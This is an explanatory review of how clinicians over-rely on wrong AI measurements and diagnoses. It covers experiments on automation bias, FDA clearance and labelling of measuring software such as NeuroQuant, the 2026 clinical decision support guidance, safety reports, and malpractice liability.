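Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, did measure accuracy without AI help. Their 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be a cause.

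The participants judged two cases without AI and then six with an AI model's rating for each diagnosis. The ratings came from a standard model in three of the six cases and from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased in the other three. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an article by Malcom and Smith from the researchers' university, reports that one biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or older. About half the participants also saw a heatmap, which colours the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model.

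| AI output | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0% (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 |

Biased ratings lowered accuracy by about four times as much as standard ratings raised it. If clinicians' trust stayed the same, a model without heatmaps would lower overall accuracy once its ratings were biased for more than about one patient in five. Clinicians always saw the unaided cases first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison with those cases, but this would hardly explain the 14-point gap in accuracy between standard and biased ratings.

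Most of the loss in accuracy came from lower specificity, according to MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy*. Clinicians more often diagnosed a disease the patient did not have, as some neuroradiologists did with brain-volume reports.

False alarms also misled readers in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers assessed 20 scans of the brain's arteries with and without AI marks. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless variation as an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery wall that can burst. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks and 7 of 30 with them. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

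The false marks therefore changed the inexperienced readers' answers in about 12 of 30 readings. The very experienced readers' results did not change, whereas in the mammography experiment wrong suggestions seem to have misled even the most senior group. But this experiment had nine readers in total, so one or two unusually independent experts could account for the difference.

### When the wrong output is a number

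All three experiments showed readers a diagnostic assessment, not a measurement: a BI-RADS category, the likelihood of a diagnosis, or a mark meaning "aneurysm". The study closest to testing a wrong measurement is *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). In it, 28 pathology experts, mostly pathologists with more than 15 years' experience, estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample were tumour cells. Laboratories need this number because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour DNA. For direct DNA sequencing, the threshold is 25%.

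The experts estimated the percentage on 20 images without help, then again two weeks later with an AI value. The researchers wanted to see how experts reacted to realistic mistakes, so they used the program's own errors instead of planting them. The program was trained on one collection of images, and they also used it on images from two others. About half of its results were highly accurate, and the rest were substantially too high or too low.

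The AI values reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had ten seconds. But they did not improve the experts' decisions about the 25% threshold. In 67 of 560 assessments, an expert whose first estimate was on the opposite side of the threshold from the AI value switched sides, which corrected 29 mistakes and introduced 38. A measurement can therefore improve average accuracy while making more of the decisions near a cut-off wrong. Some of the 67 changes would probably have happened without the AI, because an expert's estimates vary between occasions.

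Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 new mistakes by all 560 assessments and report an automation bias rate of 7%. The 560 include assessments in which this error was impossible, because the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong. Excluding such assessments can raise the rate considerably. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), clinicians judged the type of throat disease, saw an AI model's answer and could then revise their own. They switched from a right answer to the model's wrong one 24 times, which is 3% of all 800 assessments but 23.5% of the 102 in which the clinician had been right and the model wrong.

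#### How far a number pulls an estimate

With a numerical output, researchers can measure partial influence as well as outright acceptance. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI value − first estimate).

If an expert first estimates 20%, the AI gives 40% and the expert settles on 30%, the weight given to the AI's estimate is 0.5. The weight is 0 if the expert ignores the AI and 1 if the expert fully adopts its estimate. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and a study in which general practitioners judging cancer risk moved about 54% of the way towards an algorithm's advice.

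Using a regression, Rosbach and colleagues estimated a weight of 0.55 for the expert's first estimate and 0.44 for the AI value. The AI value's weight was 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. This suggests that the experts could partly tell good values from bad ones but could not fully disregard the bad ones.

The same weights could overstate the AI's influence. Suppose the true percentage is 40 and the AI gives 40, but an expert's first estimate is an unusually poor 20. Two weeks later the expert ignores the AI and estimates 35. The formula gives a weight of 0.75, although the AI had no effect. This problem is greatest when the AI is more accurate than the expert's first estimate, so it could explain part of the difference between 0.74 and 0.30. Planting errors would solve the problem, because researchers can assign false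 values at random, independently of the true ones.

Even a weight of 0.30 can move a measurement across a cut-off. Suppose the 74-year-old woman's doctor would measure her QTc as 450 ms, but the machine has printed 490 ms. If the doctor moves 30% of the way towards the machine's value, the result is 462 ms, just above the limit of 460 ms for women.

#### Errors in an outline

To measure brain volumes, software first outlines structures on a scan, a step called segmentation. Radiotherapy software outlines the tumour and nearby organs in the same way before treatment, and a physician corrects the outlines. Guberina, Khouya and colleagues studied these corrections in patients with bladder cancer in *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*. The accuracy of the corrected outlines depended strongly on the accuracy of the AI's outlines, and the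 researchers concluded that automation bias made treatment of complex target areas less precise. But some patients are harder for both software and physicians to outline, which would produce part of this relationship even if the physicians checked everything.

In *Anatomy-Change-Aware Bidirectional Selective State-Space Memory for Clinically Deployed Thoracic Radiotherapy Auto-Contouring* (2026), experts left 65.7% of AI outlines in the chest unedited. All 17 participating radiation oncologists became more accurate with the AI, so accepting its outlines was usually sensible. The study did not deliberately add errors to the outlines, so it does not show how many bad ones the experts would have accepted.

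#### Measurements compared with decisions

These studies do not settle the dispute over whether failures at the analysis stage do less damage than failures at the decision stage. The pathology experts gave bad values less weight than good ones, which supports the view that analysis failures do less damage. But bad values still caused new mistakes at the 25% threshold, and physicians' corrections did not make poor radiotherapy outlines as accurate as good ones. Comparing the studies' percentages cannot settle the dispute either, because the studies differ too much in task, error size and readers' skill.

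A proper test would show clinicians the same case with a false measurement, a false diagnosis or no output. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* comes close, because it gave residents in breast imaging false numerical risk estimates. But the estimates came with an explicit AI interpretation, so the design cannot separate the effects of the two. The researchers also counted an answer as automation bias whenever it matched the AI's wrong suggestion, which could include mistakes the resident would have made anyway.

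The size of the planted error would also need to vary. *Influence of artificial intelligence on ophthalmologists’ judgments in glaucoma* also used decision-stage output, and 30% of its AI gradings were deliberately wrong, but always by a single grade, such as "moderate" for severe disease. Such errors would be harder to notice than a severe case labelled healthy. Likewise, a clinician might catch a QT measurement that is 200 ms too short but miss one that is 20 ms too short.

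### Why readers follow a wrong result

One proposed cause is that people search less for other information once a machine has given an answer. The chest radiotherapy study measured something similar: junior oncologists asked a colleague for advice in 51.6% of cases without the AI and 13.5% with it. Their accuracy rose, so asking less did no obvious harm, but a junior who stops asking loses a chance to discover a bad outline. In the mammography experiment, average reading time fell as the session went on, which could reflect less checking or more practice. Dratsch's team planned to use eye tracking to study how radiologists make decisions with AI.

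A second possibility is that people see contrary evidence but give it too little attention. Jabbour and colleagues' heatmaps were meant to make the bias obvious, and some highlighted low bone density, which is common in old age and irrelevant to pneumonia. Clinicians still followed the ratings. They may have overlooked the warning or failed to understand it. Jabbour stressed that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means.

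*Doctors vs. Algorithms* offers more evidence for this explanation. In its first experiment, physicians gave a drug to patients, some of whom an AI had wrongly classified as highly sensitive to it. The physicians gave the misclassified patients more doses and judged the drug more effective in them. If the extra doses led to more recoveries, the wrong label would have seemed correct. The physicians may therefore have collected the evidence in a way that favoured the AI, rather than simply ignoring it.

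Anchoring has more direct support. According to *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, even an arbitrary starting value can pull estimates towards it, because people adjust too little. The weights in the pathology study fit this description, despite the doubts about their size. But moving towards a program's value is not necessarily a bias. If a doctor and a program are equally accurate and make independent errors, the average of their values (a weight of 0.5) is usually more accurate than either one.

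Anchoring on the first value also cannot explain every error. In the throat study, the clinicians recorded their own answers before they saw the AI's, and some then abandoned correct answers.

The fourth explanation is that trust grows with a tool's usual accuracy. To build trust, Dratsch and colleagues began their experiment with ten correct suggestions, but every radiologist saw them, so their effect is unknown. The physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* differed in how reliable they thought the AI was and in their attitudes to AI, but neither difference predicted how many doses they gave. In the pathology study, experts relied more on the AI when they felt more confident in their aided estimates. Confidence may have encouraged reliance, or agreeing with the AI may have made them confident. A direct test would give similar groups tools with different error rates, then show every group the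 same planted error.

Clinicians in the throat study were only slightly selective about which AI answers they adopted. When they disagreed with the model, they switched to its answer 39.2% of the time if it was right and 30.2% of the time if it was wrong, a difference that was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They seem to have trusted the model somewhat in general without being able to judge its individual answers well.

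More experienced readers usually relied less on the machine. In the pathology study, reliance, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.06 with each step up in experience (under 5 years, 5–10, 10–15 and over 15). But relying less on the machine can also lead people to reject good advice. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* tested an AI that used heart-ultrasound measurements to identify severe narrowing of the aortic valve. The AI identified every severe case in the study, whereas cardiologists without it misdiagnosed 20.6%. Their reports hardly changed when they had the AI's output, and the most experienced cardiologists were the least influenced.

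### Remedies that researchers have tested

A common proposal is to have clinicians commit to an answer before they see the machine's. In two studies that used this order, wrong output still lowered accuracy. Accuracy in the throat study rose from 55.2% to 70.0% when the model was right and fell from 38.6% to 29.9% when it was wrong. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, students and other participants interpreted X-rays and then saw a heatmap and the AI's decision. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, with a fall of 9.6 points among the students.

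Both studies used decision-stage output, and neither shows what would have happened if the same people had seen the AI output first. Having clinicians record their own reading before they see the output may therefore reduce the harm, but it does not prevent it. The record would also let a hospital see when a clinician changed a correct reading because of the AI.

Heatmaps meant to explain a model's output have done little to protect readers from wrong results. Jabbour and colleagues' biased models lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Adding heatmaps recovered 2.3 of those points, a difference that could have been due to chance. The mammography interface also had a heatmap, and radiologists still followed wrong categories. Even when the model is sound, a heatmap may add little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a review, describes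 35 neurosurgeons who read brain MRI scans with an accuracy of 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heatmap. The last increase was not statistically significant.

A heatmap shows, often vaguely, what influenced a prediction. The outline of a hippocampus or the marked end of a T wave shows exactly what the software measured, and a clinician can compare an outline with the anatomy. Outlines may therefore be useful even though heatmaps failed. The pathology experts could see which cells the program had detected, and bad values still influenced them, but the study had no group without these markings. A direct test would compare readers who see only a wrong volume with readers who also see the faulty outline behind it.

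Warnings about errors have better support, although the evidence comes from a simple task. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments with 616 participants in total, who used the proportion of dark and light cells in a tissue sample to decide whether a patient had a disease. Most groups classified 60 samples with AI advice and then 25 without it, to test whether they would keep making the AI's type of mistake. A message emphasising that the AI could be wrong reduced this carry-over. The first experiment also compared two ways of stating the same accuracy, "20% wrong" and "80% correct".

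A clinician's task is harder, and a warning may become less effective over months of correct results. The medical students in Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues' prescribing experiment made errors despite a warning, but all of them had received it, so they might have done even worse without it.

Removing time pressure seems to help a little. In the pathology study, average reliance on the AI was 0.54 with a ten-second limit and 0.48 without one. Experts abandoned the same number of correct answers for wrong AI values in each condition, 19 of 280, but those final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the limit and 19.4 without it. A countdown on each image is artificial pressure, and a long list of waiting patients might have a different effect.

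### Remedies that remain recommendations

None of these experiments gave readers a measurement with an error range, such as "QTc 480 ms, probably between 450 and 510". Dratsch suggested showing the AI's confidence in each output, and *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* recommends presenting uncertainty to users. A range might stop a doctor from treating 480 and 460 as clearly different results. It could also give false reassurance, because a range based on ordinary cases would be too narrow for a scan on which the software had outlined the wrong structure.

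The evidence partly supports flagging poor input. The index that Diaw and colleagues tested on QT measurements identified many bad values, but the test does not show whether busy clinicians would remeasure a value flagged on a printout, or whether they would check unflagged values less carefully.

Specialists also recommend training that goes beyond a general warning. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* suggests teaching users when a program is reliable, and Dratsch suggested explaining how the system reaches its results. For brain volumetry, such training could include scans blurred by movement and outlines that leave out part of the hippocampus. Researchers could test it by putting the same faults into new cases a few months later and comparing trained radiologists with untrained ones. Both also recommend making users feel accountable for their own decisions.

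## What the FDA clears, what the labels say and what safety reports show

US law relies heavily on clinicians to catch wrong measurements. The FDA reviews measuring software before it goes on sale, but for most products it assesses how well the software measures and leaves the diagnosis to the user.

### What a 510(k) clearance establishes

NeuroQuant is a class II device, the middle of three risk classes. Most devices in this class reach the market through 510(k) clearance. The company names a predicate, a similar device already legally on sale, and shows that its product is substantially equivalent. Both must have the same intended use, and no new technology may raise new questions of safety and effectiveness. A company with a new type of device and no predicate can use the De Novo route if the risk is low to moderate. Premarket approval, the strictest route, includes clinical trials and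 is mainly for high-risk devices.

Few devices that use machine learning go through the FDA's stricter routes, De Novo and premarket approval. The 2021 review that sorted 49 of them by autonomy counted 59 authorisations, of which 51 were 510(k) clearances, six were De Novo decisions and two were premarket approvals. In *Role of AI in clinical decision-making*, which covers FDA authorisations from May 2021 to April 2023, 103 of 104 devices came through 510(k).

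According to the 2017 FDA file, NeuroQuant is meant to automate the manual work of identifying, labelling and measuring brain structures. CorTechs tested the software against expert tracing, the obvious standard for that purpose, and on repeat scans of the same people. The company concluded that the product was as safe and effective as its predicate, the 2006 version. The 2017 version became the predicate in 2024.

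Nothing in this chain requires evidence that doctors diagnose dementia more accurately with a brain volume than without one. NeuroQuant's indications for use, the formal statement of what a device is for, mention no disease. They cover labelling, displaying and measuring brain structures and lesions, and comparing the volumes with reference percentiles. CorTechs would have to support a claim to detect Alzheimer's disease if it made one, but it claims only a measurement, so evidence about the measurement is enough. Doctors order the scan because a patient's memory is failing, however, and clearance does not test how well they get from a percentile to a diagnosis.

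The 2006 version already produced percentiles, and the company added them to the indications in 2017. The performance section of the 2017 summary covers only outlines and volumes. It describes no test of the reference group behind the percentiles, although a clinician is more likely to act on the percentile than on the volume in millilitres.

The 2024 FDA summary mentions "clinical validation testing", but the term has a narrower meaning there than in research. CorTechs used it for checks that the coloured images and reports were correct, met clinical expectations and were safe and effective. In their review of dementia products, Pemberton and colleagues used the term only for studies that involved clinicians or their judgements. A hospital that sees "clinically validated" in a brochure should ask the vendor which meaning is intended.

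The FDA also told CorTechs in its letters that clearance does not establish that a device complies with the agency's other requirements, such as those on manufacturing and the reporting of adverse events. It referred the company to a rule, "Misbranding by reference to premarket notification", that bars companies from presenting clearance as official approval of their products.

### A regulation first written for image archives

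The regulation that covers NeuroQuant, 21 CFR 892.2050, originally described the systems in which hospitals store and display scans. *Picture archiving and communications system* (2014), the older text in the Code of Federal Regulations, covers the transfer, display, storage and digital processing of medical images. The word "quantification" appears once, at the end of a list of software functions that also includes compression. The FDA cleared NeuroQuant under that heading in 2017, so the law classed software that measures the hippocampus as the same type of device as the archive that received its results.

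The FDA has since renamed the category "medical image management and processing system". The current wording, which Innolitics' *21 CFR 892.2050* reproduces, fits measuring software better. It includes segmentation and complex quantification, and gives the purpose as "interpretation by a trained practitioner". Every device in the category is therefore meant for a trained reader, even if its own label doesn't tell users to confirm the output.

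The regulation does not set a standard of accuracy. The special controls it lists for these Class II devices are voluntary standards for image files, image compression and a display test pattern. A program could meet all three and still outline the hippocampus badly. The required accuracy comes from the comparison with the predicate device and from pass marks in each company's file, such as the score of 0.50 that NeuroQuant's lesion network had to reach.

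The test behind a clearance can be small. The FDA cleared NeuroQuant PET in August 2026 on the basis of a summary that Innolitics (2026) reproduces. Its indications go further than the MRI program's because they include helping physicians evaluate patients for cognitive impairment. For the main test, Cortechs selected 14 of 62 available subjects from an earlier clinical study. It compared tracer uptake in two deep brain structures when experts outlined them with uptake when the software outlined them.

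The two uptake ratios differed by more than 0.1 in three or four of the subjects (21% to 29%). With so few subjects, the confidence intervals run from 5% to 58%. The company adds that true performance "may be less favorable than estimated", because neither the choice of cases nor the expert outlines were independent of the device. The software also passed a test of the amyloid scale it reports, using public data sets. None of these tests measured whether physicians evaluated cognitive impairment better with the software.

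Companies can also get advance permission for changes. The eCFR's *Radiological machine learning-based quantitative imaging software with predetermined change control plan* describes a separate category of measuring software whose specifications include planned modifications. A vendor in this category can update its algorithm within the agreed plan without a new clearance. A clinic that follows patients over several years therefore cannot use clearance dates to determine when the measuring method changed, and should ask the vendor to announce every update.

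### How labels leave the decision to the clinician

In NeuroQuant's 2017 file, CorTechs wrote "Results must be reviewed by a trained physician" only in the safety row of a table comparing the new version with the old. In the 2024 file, the company also wrote in the device description that a radiologist or neuroradiologist must review the output in clinical use. The indications in both files omit this requirement, and neither summary explains what the review should include. A radiologist could therefore claim to have met the requirement by checking the outline of the hippocampus on every slice or by glancing at the table of percentiles.

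Other manufacturers state the limit in the indications themselves. These phrases come from the labels of four assistive devices:

- "subject to verification by a qualified clinician"
- "Patient management decisions should not be made solely on the results"
- "The clinician retains the ultimate responsibility for making the pertinent diagnosis"
- "Not intended for making clinical decisions regarding patient treatment or for diagnostic purposes"

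Only the verification phrase, from a program that scores sleep studies, is an instruction to check the output. The others restrict what the clinician may do with it. A neurologist can follow the other labels by making the diagnosis herself, weighing the patient's history and memory tests, and still rely on a hippocampal volume that nobody has compared with the scan. An error in that volume could then affect her diagnosis.

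The table shows how many devices fell into each level of autonomy.

| | 49 devices, authorised up to February 2020 | 104 devices, authorised May 2021 to April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | 23 (47%) | 52% |
| Autonomous information | 12 (24%) | 27% |
| Autonomous decision | 14 (29%) | 21% |

The two samples are small, so the differences between them could be due to chance and are not evidence that manufacturers have become more cautious. *Role of AI in clinical decision-making* interprets the large assistive share as a preference for supporting human judgement over replacing it. Manufacturers may also include such phrases because the law reserves a task such as diagnosis for clinicians, or because they want to limit their responsibility if something goes wrong.

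In the sample of 49, slightly less than half of the devices that quantify something were assistive. The others, including icobrain, carried no instruction to confirm the result. The FDA did not necessarily find their measurements accurate enough to use unchecked, and Quantib ND, which carries the instruction, is not necessarily less accurate. A radiologist has the same reasons to check the outline with icobrain as with Quantib ND.

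The classification also depends on where a manufacturer's file states that a physician must review the results. The two reviewers who sorted the 49 devices agreed almost perfectly on autonomy, but they went by each device's description and indications. The files for the 2017 and 2024 versions of NeuroQuant both require physician review. By the reviewers' method, however, the 2017 version would probably count as autonomous information, because its requirement appears only in the comparison table, while the 2024 version would count as assistive.

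Labels are also one of the FDA's main answers to over-reliance. When the agency authorised OsteoDetect, a program that marks possible wrist fractures on X-rays, it identified the risk that users would make omission errors by relying too heavily on the absence of a mark and examining the image too little. In its files on new types of device, the FDA generally addresses software faults through testing and user mistakes through labelling. The experiments with planted errors give this approach limited support. A warning helped in a simple task with tissue samples, but the medical students in the prescribing experiment followed many wrong alerts even though the researchers had told them to check.

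### Why measuring software remains a medical device

Some software that advises clinicians needs no clearance at all. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria, which the agency explains in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

1. **Input:** it does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an ECG machine.
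2. **Medical information:** it displays, analyses or prints information about a patient, or general medical information such as guidelines.
3. **Recommendation:** it supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. **Independent review:** it enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

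Software has to meet all four criteria to avoid being classed as a device, and programs that measure scans or ECGs fail the input criterion. The FDA lists "making measurements" on a medical image among the functions that keep software a device. Its ECG examples include measuring repeated complexes and detecting heart rate. There is no exception for simple measurements or for results that a clinician can easily check. NeuroQuant would still be a device even if it displayed every step of its calculation.

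The exemption therefore doesn't follow the division between analysis and decision selection. A program that only reports the volume of the hippocampus needs clearance, while one that proposes diagnoses from a patient's symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values may not need it, even though its output is much closer to a decision. One possible justification is that a doctor can check a proposed diagnosis against the symptoms and laboratory values, but cannot recalculate a volume from thousands of voxels.

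Measurements from regulated software can be used in advice that is not regulated. One of the FDA's examples is software that drafts a treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment, using the diagnosis, other illnesses, age, sex and the patient's preferences. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device requirements for such software if a professional reviews and finalises the plan. The FDA would still oversee the software if it also analysed PET scans.

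If NeuroQuant left out part of the 74-year-old woman's hippocampus, and her doctor recorded a diagnosis of probable Alzheimer's disease partly because of the low percentile, the planning software would start from that diagnosis and could not detect the error. The FDA accepts the results of other devices as medical information only if people use them "in a manner consistent with the FDA-required labeling". A percentile that no radiologist had reviewed might not meet this condition, but a reader could not tell that from the number alone.

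It is less clear how the FDA would classify a recorded QTc. The agency treats a single meaningful result, such as one blood glucose test, as medical information and repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, but acknowledges a continuum between the two. Five successive RR intervals from a portable heart monitor count as a pattern. The QTc of 480 ms in the woman's record is probably a single result, although the ECG machine derived it from several beats. Software that compared it with a new prescription for donepezil would resemble one of the FDA's examples of exempt software, which flags low potassium when a doctor orders the heart drug digoxin. Software that used ECG findings to warn of a possible heart attack would still be a device, because the decision is urgent.

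### Automation bias in the 2026 guidance

The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026, and law firms described its treatment of automation bias differently. According to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026), the agency removed a discussion of automation bias and urgent decisions from its interpretation of the recommendation criterion. The firm concluded that professionals could now use software in more ways without it qualifying as a device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) both report that the agency moved the reference to automation bias.

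The text of the guidance supports Cooley and Gonzalez and Newberger. The current version, which the FDA reissued on 29 January with a minor correction, still includes the discussion of automation bias under the independent-review criterion. That discussion covers errors of commission and omission, and the agency states that the bias increases when a decision is urgent. The agency considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is when it judges whether a professional can review the basis for a recommendation.

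In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, presented at a webinar in March, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain that the agency no longer considers urgency under the recommendation criterion but still does under independent review. Sheppard Mullin was therefore right about the recommendation criterion but drew too broad a conclusion, because software has to meet all four criteria. Gonzalez and Newberger think the change makes no practical difference, since urgent or highly automated software counted as a device before and still does.

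The 2022 version, which Innolitics reproduces, warned that automation bias may be more likely when software gives a single answer instead of a list of options. The FDA has deleted that part of its argument. Under the new policy, software that gives one answer still fails the recommendation criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the FDA could have widened its reading of the criterion instead, and that enforcement discretion lets it change its position later. They add that the agency did not seek public comment on these changes, which is unusual for revisions of this size.

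In the ECG experiment in Brno, fellows did worst when shown a single wrong diagnosis and best when shown a single correct one, which partly supports the deleted warning. The risk of showing one answer therefore depends on how often that answer is right.

Cooley criticises the FDA for citing only one paper, a 2004 article from an aerospace conference, to support its concern about automation bias. The firm adds that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their work. The criticism of the citation is fair, but newer medical evidence was available. Experiments with prescribing alerts, mammograms and chest X-rays have all shown clinicians following wrong output. The claim about urgency has less support, since a ten-second limit in the pathology experiment raised reliance on the AI only slightly.

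The FDA's passage also covers clinicians' over-reliance on software but not under-reliance, so its reasoning would not apply to the neuroradiologists in Oslo who gave too little weight to an accurate percentile. The dispute does not change the legal status of programs that measure scans or ECGs, because they fail the input criterion whatever the FDA decides about automation bias.

The guidance does provide a useful list of what a clinician needs in order to check a recommendation. To meet the independent-review criterion, the FDA recommends that developers disclose:

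- the intended users and patients
- the required input data and their quality
- the general method, and the data behind it
- the results of validation studies, including groups of patients in whom performance is untested or highly variable
- missing, corrupted or unexpected data for the individual patient.

In one example, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the criterion partly because its developer does not disclose details such as breast density and ethnicity in the development and test data. NeuroQuant's 2024 summary has comparable gaps. For the brain-structure test, it gives neither the participants' state of health nor the score. Buyers may receive more detail in the full user manual, but the public can find less about this regulated measurement than the FDA recommends disclosing for software meant to stay outside regulation. A hospital could use the FDA's list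 of recommended disclosures when it asks a vendor for evidence.

### Safety reports and recalls

After a device goes on sale, its manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. Hospitals have narrower reporting duties, and clinicians can report voluntarily. In an analysis of 266 safety events involving machine-learning devices, problems in how people used a device were more likely to cause harm than faults in the device. This fits the experiments in which clinicians acted on wrong output, and suggests that testing the software alone will miss some of the most serious risks.

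The comparison could exaggerate the danger of use problems, because people may report harmless ones less often. A software crash is easy to notice, and someone may report it even if no patient is harmed, but when a clinician misreads a result without consequences, probably nobody finds out. Suppose users make 1,000 mistakes with a device and 10 of them harm a patient. If hospitals report half of the harmful mistakes and one in a hundred of the others, the FDA receives about 15 reports, and a third of them describe harm, even though only 1% of all the mistakes were harmful.

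The distinction between a use problem and a device fault is also unclear for assistive devices. If NeuroQuant outlines the woman's hippocampus wrongly and the radiologist signs the report without the required review, one analyst might classify the event as a device fault and another as a use problem. An instruction to confirm the output makes it easier to attribute the event to the user, even though a software error started it.

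In a 2025 study of 950 AI-enabled devices, diagnostic or measurement errors were the leading cause of recall. Wrong measurements are therefore a problem in products that have passed the FDA's review, as well as in experiments. But the category combines wrong numbers with wrong diagnoses, so it does not show how often measuring software alone was at fault. A recall also doesn't always take a product off the market, because companies often correct software faults with an update.

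Neither safety reports nor recalls can show how often measuring software fails. The FDA's database of safety reports does not include the number of scans or ECGs that each program processed. Ten reports would be far more worrying for a program that has measured a thousand brains than for one that has measured a million. The reports are often incomplete, and the FDA does not verify each one, so a report does not prove that the device caused the harm. Recalls depend on somebody finding the fault, so a company that monitors its product closely may recall it more often than a careless competitor.

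Counting reports without reading them can also understate the number of malfunctions. The FDA's *Product Classification* page for NeuroQuant's product code, which covers radiological image-processing systems, lists these devices as eligible for summary malfunction reporting. This lets a manufacturer combine similar malfunctions in one report.

The errors most relevant to measuring software are among the least likely to reach either database. A hippocampal volume that is 5% too low looks like any other volume. If the radiologist accepts it and the patient's later decline seems to confirm the diagnosis, nobody has a reason to file a report. An error that the radiologist notices and corrects may also go unreported because it did no harm.

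Hospitals could fill part of this gap with their own records. If a radiology department logged every scan that NeuroQuant processed, every outline that a radiologist rejected and the reason, it could calculate how often radiologists find errors. To estimate how many errors they miss, the department would need a second radiologist to check a random sample of the accepted results without knowing the first one's decision.

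## Who answers in law for a diagnosis based on a measurement

Suppose the 74-year-old woman's ECG machine had made the opposite mistake. Her heart beats 60 times a minute, so her QT and QTc are equal. The software places the end of the T wave too early and prints a QTc of 440 ms, although a careful measurement by hand would give 510 ms. Her doctor accepts the number and prescribes donepezil. Ten days later she develops torsades de pointes and survives with brain damage.

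She could claim against the doctor, the hospital and the maker of the software. In each case she would have to prove that the mistake caused her injury, which depends partly on whether the doctor would have acted differently with the correct value. If the correct value was 510 ms, the doctor probably would have, because many doctors treat 500 ms as a warning threshold. If it was 465 ms, just above the limit for women, the doctor might have prescribed the drug anyway.

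US civil courts generally ask whether acting differently would more likely than not have prevented the injury. If donepezil raised the risk of torsades in patients like her from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, it caused two of every three cases, and she could meet that standard. If it raised the risk only to 1.5 in 1,000, it caused one in three, and her claim could fail even though the measurement was wrong and nobody checked it.

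### The claim against the doctor

In the United States, a patient who sues for malpractice must show that the doctor owed her a duty of care, breached it and injured her as a result. Whether the doctor breached it depends on the standard of care, which courts traditionally based on custom, meaning the skill and knowledge that other physicians normally have, as Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer explain in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). Courts in some states now ask what a reasonable physician would have done. If most doctors accept a normal printed QTc without measuring it themselves, a doctor who did the same has a strong defence under the custom standard. Under the newer standard, a jury could decide that the custom itself is careless.

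The size of the error matters too. At 60 beats a minute, a QT of 510 ms ends just past the halfway point between two heartbeats, so someone glancing at the tracing might have had doubts. If the true value had been 470 ms, the T wave would have ended before the halfway point, and only a careful measurement would have revealed the error.

The doctor's lawyer could cite the Riyadh study, in which fewer than one in 100 patients with a normal automated value turned out to have a long QT. The patient's lawyer could reply that only about 5% of the patients in the study had a long QT, and that a doctor about to prescribe a drug that can disturb the heart's rhythm has a particular reason to check for one.

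Hindsight helps the patient's case. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once jurors can see an abnormality themselves, it is hard to persuade them to excuse a specialist for missing it. An expert witness could enlarge the woman's tracing and mark the end of the T wave in red, but the jury would not see the hundreds of ordinary tracings the doctor read that month.

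### What the medical boards expect

A state medical board decides separately on the doctor's licence. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents 71 American boards, and its policy on AI is not binding, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. FSMB's *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) makes the physician "ultimately responsible" for using AI and accountable for any harm that follows.

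Under this policy, a doctor should be able to give a reason for following an AI's recommendation, and should record why if they depart from it. Following it without a reason may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. "The machine printed 440" would therefore be a poor answer to a board. A better answer would be that the doctor had looked at the T wave, asked about fainting and checked the patient's potassium.

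The FSMB also warns that over-reliance on AI can lead to misdiagnosis and loss of skill, and that a doctor who underrates AI may deny patients its benefits. The FDA's guidance covers only over-reliance. Even when people cannot follow how the software works, the FSMB expects the doctor to offer a reasonable interpretation of how it reached its output. A doctor can do this when a program marks the end of the T wave, but it would be much harder with a network such as QTcNet, which estimates QTc without marking the waves.

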